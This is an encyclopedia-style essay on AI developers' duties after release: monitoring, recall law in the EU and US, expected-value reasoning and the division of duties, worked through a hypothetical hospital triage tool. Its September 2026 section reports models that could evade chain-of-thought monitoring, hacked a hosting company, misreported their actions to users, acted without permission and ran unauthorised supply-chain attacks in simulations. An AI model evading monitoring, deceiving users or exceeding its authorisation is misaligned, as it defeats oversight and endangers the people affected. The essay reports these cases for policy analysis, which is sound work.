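# Ethical responsibility for AI systems after release

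## Stages, parties and kinds of responsibility

Ethical responsibility for AI systems after release consists of the duties that people who build or run an AI system have once others begin using it. They have to monitor the system, correct its faults, warn the people it may harm, withdraw it if necessary, and answer for damage it has done. The subject draws on moral philosophy, engineering ethics and product law, and many of its best-documented cases involve driverless cars and chatbots.

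Ethical responsibility for AI systems after release is a newer subject than the ethics of AI design. For years most writers on AI ethics focused on the principles that should guide a system before anyone used it. Then several released systems caused public controversy. In November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists, and took it down three days later, after users found that it invented scientific papers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI over ChatGPT's handling of personal data and lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy until it had met the authority's demands.

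### One system from design to retirement

One invented but ordinary example is a hospital triage tool. A nurse types a few lines about a patient who has just arrived, and the tool suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. A software company built the tool on a general model, a large AI model that can do many tasks. Another firm trained that model and offers it over the internet.

Both firms are developers because each builds a model or system and offers it to others. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), uses the term "provider" for a developer and "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a system around a model, whether its own or somebody else's. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own setting, and the nurse is the user. The patient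 does not use the tool but is an affected person, as is anyone else the system can harm.

At the design stage, the triage company decides what the tool is for. This choice has legal weight because the AI Act determines a system's "intended purpose" partly from the provider's sales material and public statements. If a salesman promises that the tool also works for children, the company must answer for that use too. The firm that trained the general model made its own choices earlier, perhaps without triage in mind.

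Testing starts with old patient records and may move on to a live trial in one emergency department. Under the AI Act, a live trial that meets certain conditions does not count as placing the system on the market. For moral purposes, this report dates release earlier, to when people outside the organisation that built the system first get it, because a patient in the trial can be harmed like any other patient.

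On general release, the hospital decides whether to buy the tool and which patients to use it on. Once it is in use, different parties learn different things about it. Nurses see odd rankings, the hospital sees what happened to the patients, and the triage company sees its logs if the contract allows. The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience of the system in use to spot any need for immediate correction.

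The model firm can update the system by replacing the general model, the triage company by rewriting its instructions to the model, and the hospital by changing the form that nurses fill in. The AI Act classes larger changes as "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. Any of the three parties can also retire the tool. The hospital can stop using it, the triage company can end support, or the model firm can shut down the underlying model version, in which case the hospital may have no say.

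A regulator, which EU law calls the market surveillance authority, oversees all of them. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, lists tools that prioritise emergency patients without making a clinical assessment as "high-risk" systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. Those duties do not apply yet. According to Validaitor, a compliance vendor, they start on 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, which might include tools with a diagnostic function.

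### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the model firm updates its general model over a weekend. The new version processes terse notes differently, and the triage tool begins to rank some heart attacks as non-urgent. On Monday two nurses tell the hospital's IT manager that the rankings look wrong. He files their messages and does nothing. On Wednesday a woman with chest pain waits three hours and suffers lasting damage. Who is responsible for her injury?

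The model firm and the nurse both caused the harm, in the sense that a doctor would have seen the patient sooner if the firm hadn't updated the model or if the nurse hadn't accepted the ranking. But causing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. The model firm, for example, may have announced the change well in advance and tested it on every use it knew about.

Philosophers also speak of forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen. The triage company had a duty to check the new version before letting it into an emergency department, because it knew the task and, we can suppose, could have stayed on the old version for a month. The hospital had a duty to pass on the nurses' reports. Such duties exist before any accident and can continue after one, since somebody still has to stop the tool on Thursday morning, whoever was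 at fault on Wednesday.

Blame concerns past conduct, and a person normally deserves it only if they knew of the danger, or were in a position to know, and could have acted. That description fits the IT manager well, but it fits the nurse poorly if she was trained to trust the ranking and had forty people waiting.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate, and it can exist without blame. The hospital may have to pay for its manager's failure. Under the EU's product liability directive, the triage company may owe damages for a defective product no matter how careful it was.

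On these facts, the model firm caused the harm, the triage company had the duty to prevent it, the manager deserves the blame and the hospital pays compensation. Small changes to the facts would change each of these judgments. If a doctor had happened to catch every wrong ranking, there would be no injury to compensate, but the manager would still have ignored the same two messages. These distinctions help in assessing denials of responsibility, since a developer that truthfully says "our model did not cause this" may still have had a duty to help stop it.

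### What a correction can consist of

A corrective action is any step after release that reduces a system's danger, from a notice to permanent shutdown. For the triage tool the options look like this:

- With a warning, the company leaves the tool as it is and tells hospitals not to rely on its rankings for chest pain.
- With a patch, it changes the tool while hospitals go on using it, for instance by adding a rule that sends every chest-pain case straight to a doctor.
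- With a restriction, the company or the hospital narrows who may use the tool, or for what. Midjourney, a company that runs an image generator, did both in 2023 after fake pictures of public figures spread: it suspended free trials and refused requests containing words such as "arrested".
- With a rollback, the model firm or the triage company puts an earlier version back in place of the current one. This works only if someone has kept the earlier version in running order.
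- With a withdrawal, the company stops supplying the tool to new hospitals. Those that already have it keep it.
- With a recall, the company acts on the systems already in users' hands.

The last of these is where the law gets confusing, because officials on the two sides of the Atlantic use "recall" for different things.

### Which corrections count as a recall

European lawmakers first defined recalls and withdrawals for physical goods, and the AI Act adopted these terms. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, defines a recall as any measure meant to get a product back from the consumer, and a withdrawal as any measure meant to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. The regulation covers only products that consumers are meant or likely to use, so it does not cover a tool for triage nurses.

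The draft of that Act defined recall as achieving the return of an AI system to its provider after it had been made available to users. This definition fits software poorly. If a company switched off a dangerous hosted tool, that would not count as a recall, because nothing was returned. A 2023 definition from the AI ethics literature avoids this problem by focusing on function. It defines recall as any action that aims to prevent an AI system's use, temporarily or permanently, and so avert the harm a faulty system might do. This covers withdrawal as well as recall, whatever method the developer uses.

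The Act as adopted moved most of the way towards this view. The European Commission's text of Article 3 adds "taking out of service or disabling the use" to return, so switching off a hosted tool now counts as recall. Lawmakers kept withdrawal as a separate term. They left both definitions unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the current wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms. The Act's definition of recall concerns systems made available to deployers, and someone who uses a chatbot privately at home is not a deployer under the Act. Cutting off only private users therefore fits that definition poorly, although the functional definition would cover it. The functional definition's weakness is that it is very broad. Midjourney's suspension of free trials arguably meets it, even though subscribers could keep using the service.

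American regulators have never defined a recall by whether the product is returned. For medical devices, *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A correction can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label, made without moving the device. The FDA also uses the term "market withdrawal" for removals and corrections that involve minor violations or none, which is not what Europeans mean by withdrawal.

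Vehicle law is similar. GovInfo's *Title 49* requires a maker that must give notice of a safety defect to remedy it free of charge, by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price. A recall is "open" from the time the maker gives notice until it provides the remedy, and neither the duty nor the open status depends on moving the vehicle.

In 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update that helped their driver-assistance system detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in poor light. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, was investigating collisions at the time, and Tesla had not filed a recall. In a letter to the company, NHTSA (2021) stated that a maker whose remote update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice, within five working days of when it knew or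 should have known of the defect. The agency then asked Tesla for information that a silent update does not provide: which incidents had prompted the change, whether it would have altered the outcome of each collision under investigation, and why some cars could not receive it.

The following year, Tesla had to recall 1.1 million cars for windows that might pinch a passenger. The remedy was a remote update, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, called the recall terminology "outdated & inaccurate". InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* partly agreed, arguing that the word alarms owners who need not visit a workshop and hurts the maker's reputation ("OTA" stands for over-the-air). The complaint is fair as a matter of ordinary English, but the label also triggers a procedure. As Bloomberg Law describes it, the maker must notify NHTSA, which lists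 the recall publicly, then report on progress and write to every owner by first-class mail, even if the remote fix is already complete. If NHTSA dropped the label without replacing the procedure, a company could repair a dangerous defect without anyone outside learning about it.

Remote recalls are no longer rare. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), recalls that makers fixed wholly or partly over the air covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15 per cent of the 29.3 million recalled that year.

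The table applies the four approaches to the same events.

| Event | EU consumer products | AI Act as adopted | 2023 functional definition | US vehicle law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users send the product back | Recall | Recall | Recall | Recall, if for a safety defect |
| The developer disables it remotely | Not a recall on the wording | Recall | Recall | Recall, if for a safety defect |
| The developer patches it and use continues | Not a recall | Not a recall | Not a recall | Recall, if for a safety defect |
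| The developer only stops new supply | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Recall | Not a recall by itself |

The third row matters most for AI, because developers patch their systems all the time. Under the American rule, they must decide for each patch whether they are improving a product or repairing a dangerous one. That is usually easy to tell for a car window, but it may not be for a general model that its developer retrains every few months, with thousands of small changes in behaviour.

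### How an AI system differs from a toaster

A toaster leaves its maker's control when the shop sells it. The maker can still write to the buyer but cannot change the toaster. The triage tool's rankings, by contrast, all come from computers that the model firm operates, and either developer can change the tool overnight without the hospital noticing. Being able to correct a system remotely also means being able to break it, as happened with the weekend update.

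EU lawmakers have begun to match providers' duties to the control they keep after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans certain AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. Its preamble suggests that providers who keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the provider distributed the system, for example through open-source release.

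A toaster that is safe in one kitchen is nearly always safe in another. The triage tool, however, might work well in a hospital where nurses write full sentences and badly in one where they use abbreviations, even though both run identical software and neither copy is malfunctioning. The law partly accounts for this. Under the European Union's product safety regulation, safety assessors must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature requires, and the AI Act's concept of foreseeable misuse includes a system's interaction with other AI systems. Some evidence about such a tool cannot exist until people use it, and the hospital, rather than either developer, then holds much of that evidence.

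The largest difference is that the operator of a hosted AI tool, such as one used for hospital triage, can switch it off everywhere within minutes. Car makers have to reach their customers one at a time, and they never reach many of them. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the average completion rate for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 at 65.8 per cent. The rate is about 87 per cent for cars up to three years old and falls for older cars, as vehicles change hands and letters go to old addresses. But switching off a triage tool everywhere also takes it away, within minutes, from hospitals where it worked well and staff had come to depend on it. Harm from taking away something people rely on is reliance harm, which makers of products such as toasters seldom have to consider.

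The switch also has limits. When a developer blocks a service in one country, users there can often get round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. If the triage company had built its tool on an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone keep and run a copy, the model's developer could not switch it off at all. The developer would be worse placed than the toaster maker, who has to put a type, batch or serial number on the product and may know which shops sold it.

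## How a recall decision differs from a release decision

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. It kept the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in service, although a senator had asked the company to reconsider its release. Whether the two decisions are consistent depends on which differences between releasing a system and leaving it running matter morally, and which only make one decision harder to make.

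### OpenAI and Google in September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), it was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI offered it only to businesses at first so they could address vulnerabilities. For a model at that level, OpenAI required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model.

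Critics soon raised a different worry, about monitoring. Overseers read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI conceded in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. It added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

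On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing reports that OpenAI's changes had made the model "even less auditable and more prone to deception" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen followed a day later with more specific questions, which TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* summarised. He asked what risk standard OpenAI had applied when it approved the release and whether it had evaluated the model with government agencies. He also asked whether there had been further incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted OpenAI to stop offering the model to the public unless it could show that it could monitor the model well enough. He set a deadline of 17 September.

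OpenAI's replies at the time were more general. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told critical researchers that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (The Next Web, 2026), and promised to write more. In a change dated 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. In a reply to Van Hollen and another senator, reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), a spokesman called the Hugging Face incident a warning and pointed to OpenAI's investigation and published report, but this did not answer the question about the release standard. On 29 September Van Hollen wrote that he was "still waiting for answers to key questions", in a post reproduced in lamplighter's *OpenAI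 Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026).

By then OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

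On the same day, 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in service. AISI had tested the model before its public release, in simulated cybersecurity exercises that gave it the chance to carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets without authorisation, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reported the rate in the headline *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figure does not measure what customers would see. The model also often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, although it attacked some targets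 that it had described as real.

OpenAI may have been consistent, because if GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, a single safety standard could rule out the former and allow the latter. But a comparison with its successor cannot show that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to stay in service. To show that, OpenAI needed either an absolute standard that the model met or an argument that removing it would do more harm than leaving it in service, and the replies above contain neither.

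Two days later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave access only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Which differences are moral

After release, a developer can count harms that it could previously only predict. This changes only the evidence for deciding what to do next. A recall cannot undo past injuries, so they matter to the decision as evidence of future harm. That evidence can be less reliable than a good test, for instance when a dangerous failure is rare and few people have used the system yet. The developer also has a duty to explain past injuries and repair the harm, whether or not it recalls the system.

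Nobody can name the people whom a new triage tool will injure. After the weekend update in the earlier example, the hospital can name one person the tool injured, the woman with chest pain. Switching off the tool on Thursday does nothing for her, but it protects Friday's patients, who are as anonymous as they would have been before release. The shutdown therefore isn't a case of saving a named person, which people tend to give more to do than to prevent a larger number of anonymous deaths. Some philosophers defend that preference on the grounds that a named person has a claim that a statistical one lacks. Separately from the shutdown, the hospital can list everyone the tool ranked since Saturday and call back those who may still be in danger.

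Knowledge makes a moral difference. Someone is negligent if they should have noticed a danger and did not, and reckless if they see a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Suppose the triage tool injures one patient on Monday morning, before anyone has noticed a fault, and another on Tuesday, after the IT manager has read the nurses' messages. The software and the injuries are identical, but by Tuesday the IT manager knew about the fault. A release can be reckless in the same way if the developer has seen the failed tests. Recall decisions raise the problem more often because evidence keeps arriving while the system runs. In hindsight, though, two messages in a full inbox can look clearer than they were at the time.

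If recklessness requires knowledge, a company might try to avoid blame by not looking for defects. American vehicle regulators prevent this by counting a maker's deadline from when it knew or should have known of a defect. The moral rule for AI developers should be the same, because a developer that turns off its logs to avoid bad news has chosen not to know.

If nobody acts, an unreleased system stays unreleased and a released one keeps running. This difference matters greatly in practice, because the default stands when the evidence is unclear, but it has no moral weight of its own. One way to check for its influence is to ask whether the developer would release the system today, knowing what it knows now. If it would not, it must justify keeping the system available by pointing to something that the release itself changed. Van Hollen in effect reversed the default when he asked OpenAI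 to stop offering GPT-6 Astra unless it could show that it could monitor the model.

Waiting also carries risk. Patients wait longer when a useful triage tool is not released, and a model that the public cannot use may still run inside the company that built it. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers but did not remove the danger. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed to OpenAI's repeated failure to secure its models internally and noted that the company planned to build future versions on the same base model.

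People come to depend on an AI system after its release. If hospitals have dismantled their old triage procedures because they use an AI tool, withdrawing the tool can injure patients. This potential harm is a moral reason to treat a released system differently from an equally risky one that hasn't been released.

A company should not count money already spent or embarrassment as reasons against a recall, because the money is gone whatever it decides and the embarrassment does not reduce anyone's injuries. Money and reputation still distort judgement, and they can do so before release as well as after it. Jackson noted that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer event and that users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He concluded that a private company should not make this decision alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford likewise called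 for independent oversight, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Their argument is stronger for recall, because by then the company has revenue to lose and a public assurance of safety to take back.

### Is leaving a system in service an act?

Many people judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. If leaving a system in service were merely a failure to prevent harm, a developer could demand stronger evidence for recalling it than for cancelling a release.

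This is somewhat plausible for a sold product such as a toaster, whose maker plays no part in its later use. But the model firm in the triage example supplies its hosted model every day and charges for each new answer. It is like a bakery that keeps selling loaves from a contaminated batch. The philosopher Philippa Foot counted a person as the agent of a harm if they started the sequence of events that led to it or kept that sequence going. On her account, the model firm is an agent of Tuesday's injury as well as Monday's.

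A firm that keeps an AI system running is doing something even on days when the servers run by themselves and the only thing a person could do is switch them off. Bodily movement is a poor test of whether someone is acting. A factory owner who installs an automatic valve that empties waste into a river every night pollutes the river every night, even while he sleeps.

The distinction between acting and failing to act does little to excuse the maker of a sold product either. In *R v Miller* (House of Lords, 1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He argued that he had merely failed to act. The judges upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and done nothing about it once he knew. A toaster maker that learns of a fire risk is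 in a similar position, because it put the toasters in people's kitchens by selling them.

Each further day of running a hosted system needs the same kind of justification as the original release. A maker that no longer controls its product still has a duty to respond, but has less power to carry it out.

### One standard or special duties

On one view, a single standard of expected harm covers both release and recall. A developer multiplies each possible harm of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and compares the total with the expected good. It then chooses the option with the best balance on the evidence it has. The same standard applies even when people already rely on the system, warning signs have appeared, or delay would cause losses, though these change the estimates. Some senators seem to have taken a similar view in an August 2026 letter to the Trump administration.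 In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, they asked what standards officials used to restrict a model for national security reasons, and listed its release and its "continued deployment" together.

There is a good argument for holding both decisions to the same standard. A bad ranking injures a patient just as badly whether the tool is new or has been running for years. If the standards differed, a company could keep running a system while admitting that it should never launch it, without pointing to people who now depend on it or to any other change since release.

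Adding up benefits and harms leaves out who receives each. Suppose the triage tool shortens the wait for thousands of adults but misjudges a few hundred sick children. The total benefit of keeping it may outweigh the total harm, yet the parents can reasonably ask why their children should be harmed for other people's convenience. Judging by the total also gives the developer no more reason to act than it would give a stranger with access to the off switch.

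A defender of the single standard can partly answer both complaints by giving extra weight to severe or unfairly distributed harm and by assigning the duty to act to the developer. The developer holds the logs and can shut the system down, so it can prevent harm most easily. This reason for assigning it the duty is weaker when it has lost control of its system. Most people would think it still owed a warning to the people it had put in danger, even if an outsider could warn them just as easily.

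The rival view starts from that thought. Someone who exposes others to a risk takes on special duties to watch for the danger, warn them of it, end it if possible and make up for the damage. The developer owes these duties to particular people, so it cannot simply weigh their injuries against its revenue or its other customers' satisfaction. Before release nobody is exposed, and the developer can meet its obligations by keeping the system to itself, but after release it no longer has that option. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, expressed a similar intuition in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre. He observed that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The same is true of leaving such a car on the road.

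Car brakes sometimes fail, and human triage nurses sometimes make mistakes. If creating a risk were always wrong, nobody could release anything, and patients who would have benefited would suffer. Defenders of special duties therefore have to say which risks are acceptable. Their best answer is that a system wrongs nobody if it improves the prospects of each person it puts at risk. Suppose a tool cuts every patient's chance of a dangerous wait from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Every patient has reason to accept it in advance, including those it will later fail. A tool that helps adults at children's expense would fail this test, as would a delivery robot that benefits shoppers but endangers pedestrians.

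With these revisions, the two views agree about most cases. Expected harm is the better guide to whether a system should be running, if harm to people who bear a risk without sharing the benefit gets extra weight. The developer's role in creating the risk better explains why it must monitor the system, stop it when necessary, and bear the cost, even when others could do the work as easily.

### What being able to withdraw is worth

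A release decision also depends on the recall decision that may follow it. For example, a system might be due to run for 12 months, and only use will show whether it is sound or defective. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is sound and does 8 units of good a month, and a 10 per cent chance that it is defective and does 100 units of harm a month.

The expected good is 0.9 × 8 × 12, or 86.4 units. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or 10 units, for each month that a defective system stays in service. The value of release therefore depends on how quickly the developer would find the defect and withdraw the system.

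| When the developer withdraws a defective system | Expected good | Expected harm | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 86.4 | 10 | 76.4 |
| After 6 months | 86.4 | 60 | 26.4 |
| After about 8.6 months | 86.4 | 86.4 | 0 |
| Never | 86.4 | 120 | −33.6 |

In this example, a developer that cannot withdraw the system should not release it. If the developer can withdraw it and would take a month to detect a problem, it should release the system, even though nothing else has changed. Release is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about 8.6 months.

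The same standard can also lead to opposite decisions at the same level of risk. Suppose the first month's evidence is useless, so that the chance of a defect is still 10 per cent, and the developer sees no prospect of learning more. Another month of service then has an expected value of 7.2 − 10, or −2.8 units. The developer should now withdraw the system, although it was right to release it when it could expect to learn from its use. Without that benefit, and leaving dependants aside, keeping the system in service has a positive expected value only if the chance of a defect is below about 7.4 per cent.

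The example favours release by assuming that harm arrives evenly each month and that the developer is certain to recognise it. If a defective system did all 1,200 units of harm in its first week, withdrawing it after a month would prevent none of it, and release would again be worth −33.6. A leaked method for making a weapon might cause harm this quickly.

If a defective system would be withdrawn after one month, release has positive expected value even when the chance of a defect is as high as 49 per cent. The first month's patients would then face almost even odds of being exposed to a defect, which the developer would discover from their cases. Anyone who believes that developers have special duties to the people they expose to risk will object, and the objection seems right unless those patients have agreed to the trial or stand to gain from it themselves.

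A smaller start can reduce this problem. If the developer gives the system to a tenth of its users in the first month and still detects a defect by the end of that month, the expected loss for the month is only 0.28 units. The remaining 11 months are worth 79.2, so the total is 78.9, slightly more than from an immediate full release. Phased launches like GPT-6 Astra's and restricted ones like Gemini 4 Argon's follow this reasoning. This reasoning holds only if the first users resemble the later ones enough to reveal the defect.

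The example can also be used to test Leslie's (2019) influential guidance for public-sector teams on designing and using AI systems, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. Leslie distinguished anticipatory accountability, which covers the decisions a team makes before a system affects anyone, from remedial accountability, which covers correction and justification afterwards. He argued that teams should give priority to the anticipatory kind and treat remedy as a necessary fallback, because sound preparation can prevent irreparable harm.

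Suppose a developer has to choose between testing a system before release and being able to withdraw it quickly afterwards. A test that catches half of all defective systems, and never rejects a sound one, halves the expected harm. If the developer can't withdraw the system, release after this test is worth 86.4 − 60, or 26.4. Releasing an untested system that the developer can withdraw after a month is worth 76.4, so on these figures Leslie's order of priority is wrong. The test would have to catch about 92 per cent of defective systems to do as well, and the limits of testing before release can make that rate hard to reach.

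If all the harm comes at once, however, the half-effective test is still worth 26.4 and the withdrawal has a negative value, so Leslie is right about sudden and irreversible harm. Another point in his favour is that a developer can withdraw a system quickly only if it has arranged beforehand to keep the logs, preserve an earlier version and secure the contractual right to switch the system off. Much of the work of remedial accountability therefore has to be done at the anticipatory stage, and a team that treats remedy as a fallback may not do it.

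### Models whose copies nobody can call back

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, so the last row of the table, where release is worth −33.6, seems to apply.

After an open release, the developer can still issue a warning and publish a corrected version, and for some harms many users will respond. If the developer discovers the defect after one month, release is still worthwhile as long as less than about 69 per cent of the harmful use continues despite these measures. How much continues depends on the kind of harm. A hospital will want to stop using a triage model once it learns that the model misjudges chest pain, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software will not, and may learn from the warning that the model is good at it. Open release is therefore much easier to defend when the main danger is accidents rather than deliberate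 misuse.

Part of the case for publishing weights is that nobody can withdraw them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored them gradually after negotiations. A customer running its own copy of an open-weight model faces no such interruption. In a letter that August, quoted by MeriTalk, the Senate Democrats warned that the administration's unpredictability was giving customers a reason to adopt open-weight models from China.

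In the triage example, a hospital that ran its own copy of the general model would not have received the weekend update, and its patients' notes would have stayed on its own computers. Outside researchers could have examined the model for faults and repaired some of them without the developer's permission. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing another adds less harm than a calculation that ignores the existing model would suggest, though it may also add less good.

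In the example, an irreversible release breaks even if these benefits of openness raise the good that a sound system does from 8 to about 11.1 units a month, an increase of nearly 40 per cent. Alternatively, the developer could learn enough before publication to bring the chance of a defect below 7.4 per cent. Some open models probably meet one of these conditions, particularly small ones with modest capabilities. A developer would need much stronger evidence to openly release a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks than to offer it as a hosted service.

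A developer can obtain some of that evidence by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. It can always open a hosted model, but it cannot undo an open release. Waiting a few months gives up some of the benefits of openness, but it lets the developer withdraw the model during the period when it is learning the most. The evidence will still be incomplete, because people who hold the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer's record of hosted use will not show how the model behaves after that.

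## Dividing the duties among developer, deployer and user

In the triage example, two nurses noticed the faulty rankings on Monday, and the woman with chest pain arrived on Wednesday. The model firm, the triage company and the hospital could each have stopped the tool in between, but none did. The hospital's IT manager may have assumed that the triage company was watching, and the triage company may have assumed that hospitals would call if anything looked odd. The parties need to agree before release on who does what, because once a fault appears, each has a plausible reason to think it is somebody else's job.

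### Grounds for assigning a duty

The most natural basis for dividing the duties is control. Whoever can change or stop a system should do so when it endangers people, and it makes no sense to demand this of someone who can't. For a hosted tool, this assigns the duty to the two developers. But the model firm, which can change every ranking in the hospital, doesn't know that the nurses there write "CP" for chest pain.

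Knowledge is a reason to give the duty to the hospital instead, because only the hospital learns that a patient whom the tool ranked as non-urgent was having a heart attack. As with blame, knowledge here has to include what a party could easily have found out.

Many people also feel that those who profit from a risk should bear its costs. That is a good reason to charge the triage company for monitoring, but a poor way to decide who should do the monitoring, since the company's shareholders profit from the tool but probably could not read its logs.

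Capacity means having the money, staff and skill for a task, which is different from having power over the system. A small hospital can stop using the tool whenever it likes but may have no one on staff who can tell a fault from a run of bad luck. If capacity were the only test, the model firm, probably the richest of the three, would have to do nearly everything. The political philosopher David Miller objected in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) that judging by capacity takes into account only who can help now and ignores how the trouble came about.

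Other duties come with a role. A nurse owes care to her patients, whatever software the hospital has bought. Roles are useful because they make a specific person responsible for a duty, but they are easy to abuse. For example, a hospital can put "human overseer" in a nurse's job description but give her forty patients and no authority to overrule anything.

In easy cases, all these grounds support giving a duty to the same party. The model firm should record which version of its model produced each answer, because it runs the computers, knows when the version changes, earns money from every answer and can easily afford the storage. The duty to spot a bad ranking is harder to assign, because the hospital has the evidence, the developers have most of the control and the skill, and the nurse has the role that brings her closest to the patient.

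Such conflicts are easier to manage if each ground is used to settle a different question. Control is the best guide to who must act, knowledge to who must speak up, and benefit to who pays. If the party that should act lacks the capacity, those who profit should supply it, and if nobody will, the hospital should not use the tool. A party that hands a duty to someone else must still check that the other can perform it.

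### Who does what for the triage tool

The table applies this to the tool as the hospital first bought it, with both developers running their parts remotely.

| Duty | Model firm | Triage company | Hospital | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records which model version gave each answer | Records each note, each ranking and the instructions in force | Records what happened to each patient | Records when she overrides a ranking |
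| Watching | Looks for faults that appear across many customers | Compares rankings with outcomes across hospitals | Checks its own patients' outcomes and names someone to read staff reports | Reports rankings that look wrong |
| Switching off | May withdraw a model version, with notice unless the danger is immediate | May disable the tool for one hospital or all | May stop using the tool at any hour | May ignore the ranking for the patient in front of her |
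| Paying for the watching | Pays for its own tests and records | Pays for the shared analysis, and recovers the cost in its price | Pays for staff time spent on local review | Pays nothing |

Several parties are deliberately allowed to switch the tool off, because a mistaken delay can lead to a death, while a mistaken shutdown slows triage for some hours, provided the hospital has kept its old procedure. But if three parties share one watching duty, each can leave it to the others, so the table gives each of them a different thing to watch.

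The triage company pays for the shared analysis because one analysis serves every hospital. If each hospital paid for its own, the poorest would monitor the tool least, and their patients would be the least safe. The hospitals still bear part of the cost through the price they pay for the tool, which is reasonable because they benefit from it too.

The company can do this work only if hospitals send it patient outcomes, which are confidential medical records. The contract has to specify which records hospitals will share, in what form, and who may read them. A hospital can test the arrangement by asking who would act at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and whether that person has the password needed to do so.

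### How the duties move when the facts change

If the hospital fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own notes, it takes over some of the control. The triage company's tests no longer describe the tool that the nurses use, so the hospital must test the new version before it goes live and watch it more closely afterwards. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and the resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A hospital that fine-tunes on chest-pain notes must therefore also check the model's advice on other subjects.

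The developer of a triage system keeps some duties after a hospital fine-tunes it. The developer must tell the hospital about known faults, because fine-tuning may not remove them. If the developer offered fine-tuning as a feature, it should also have worked out what hospitals were likely to break by using it.

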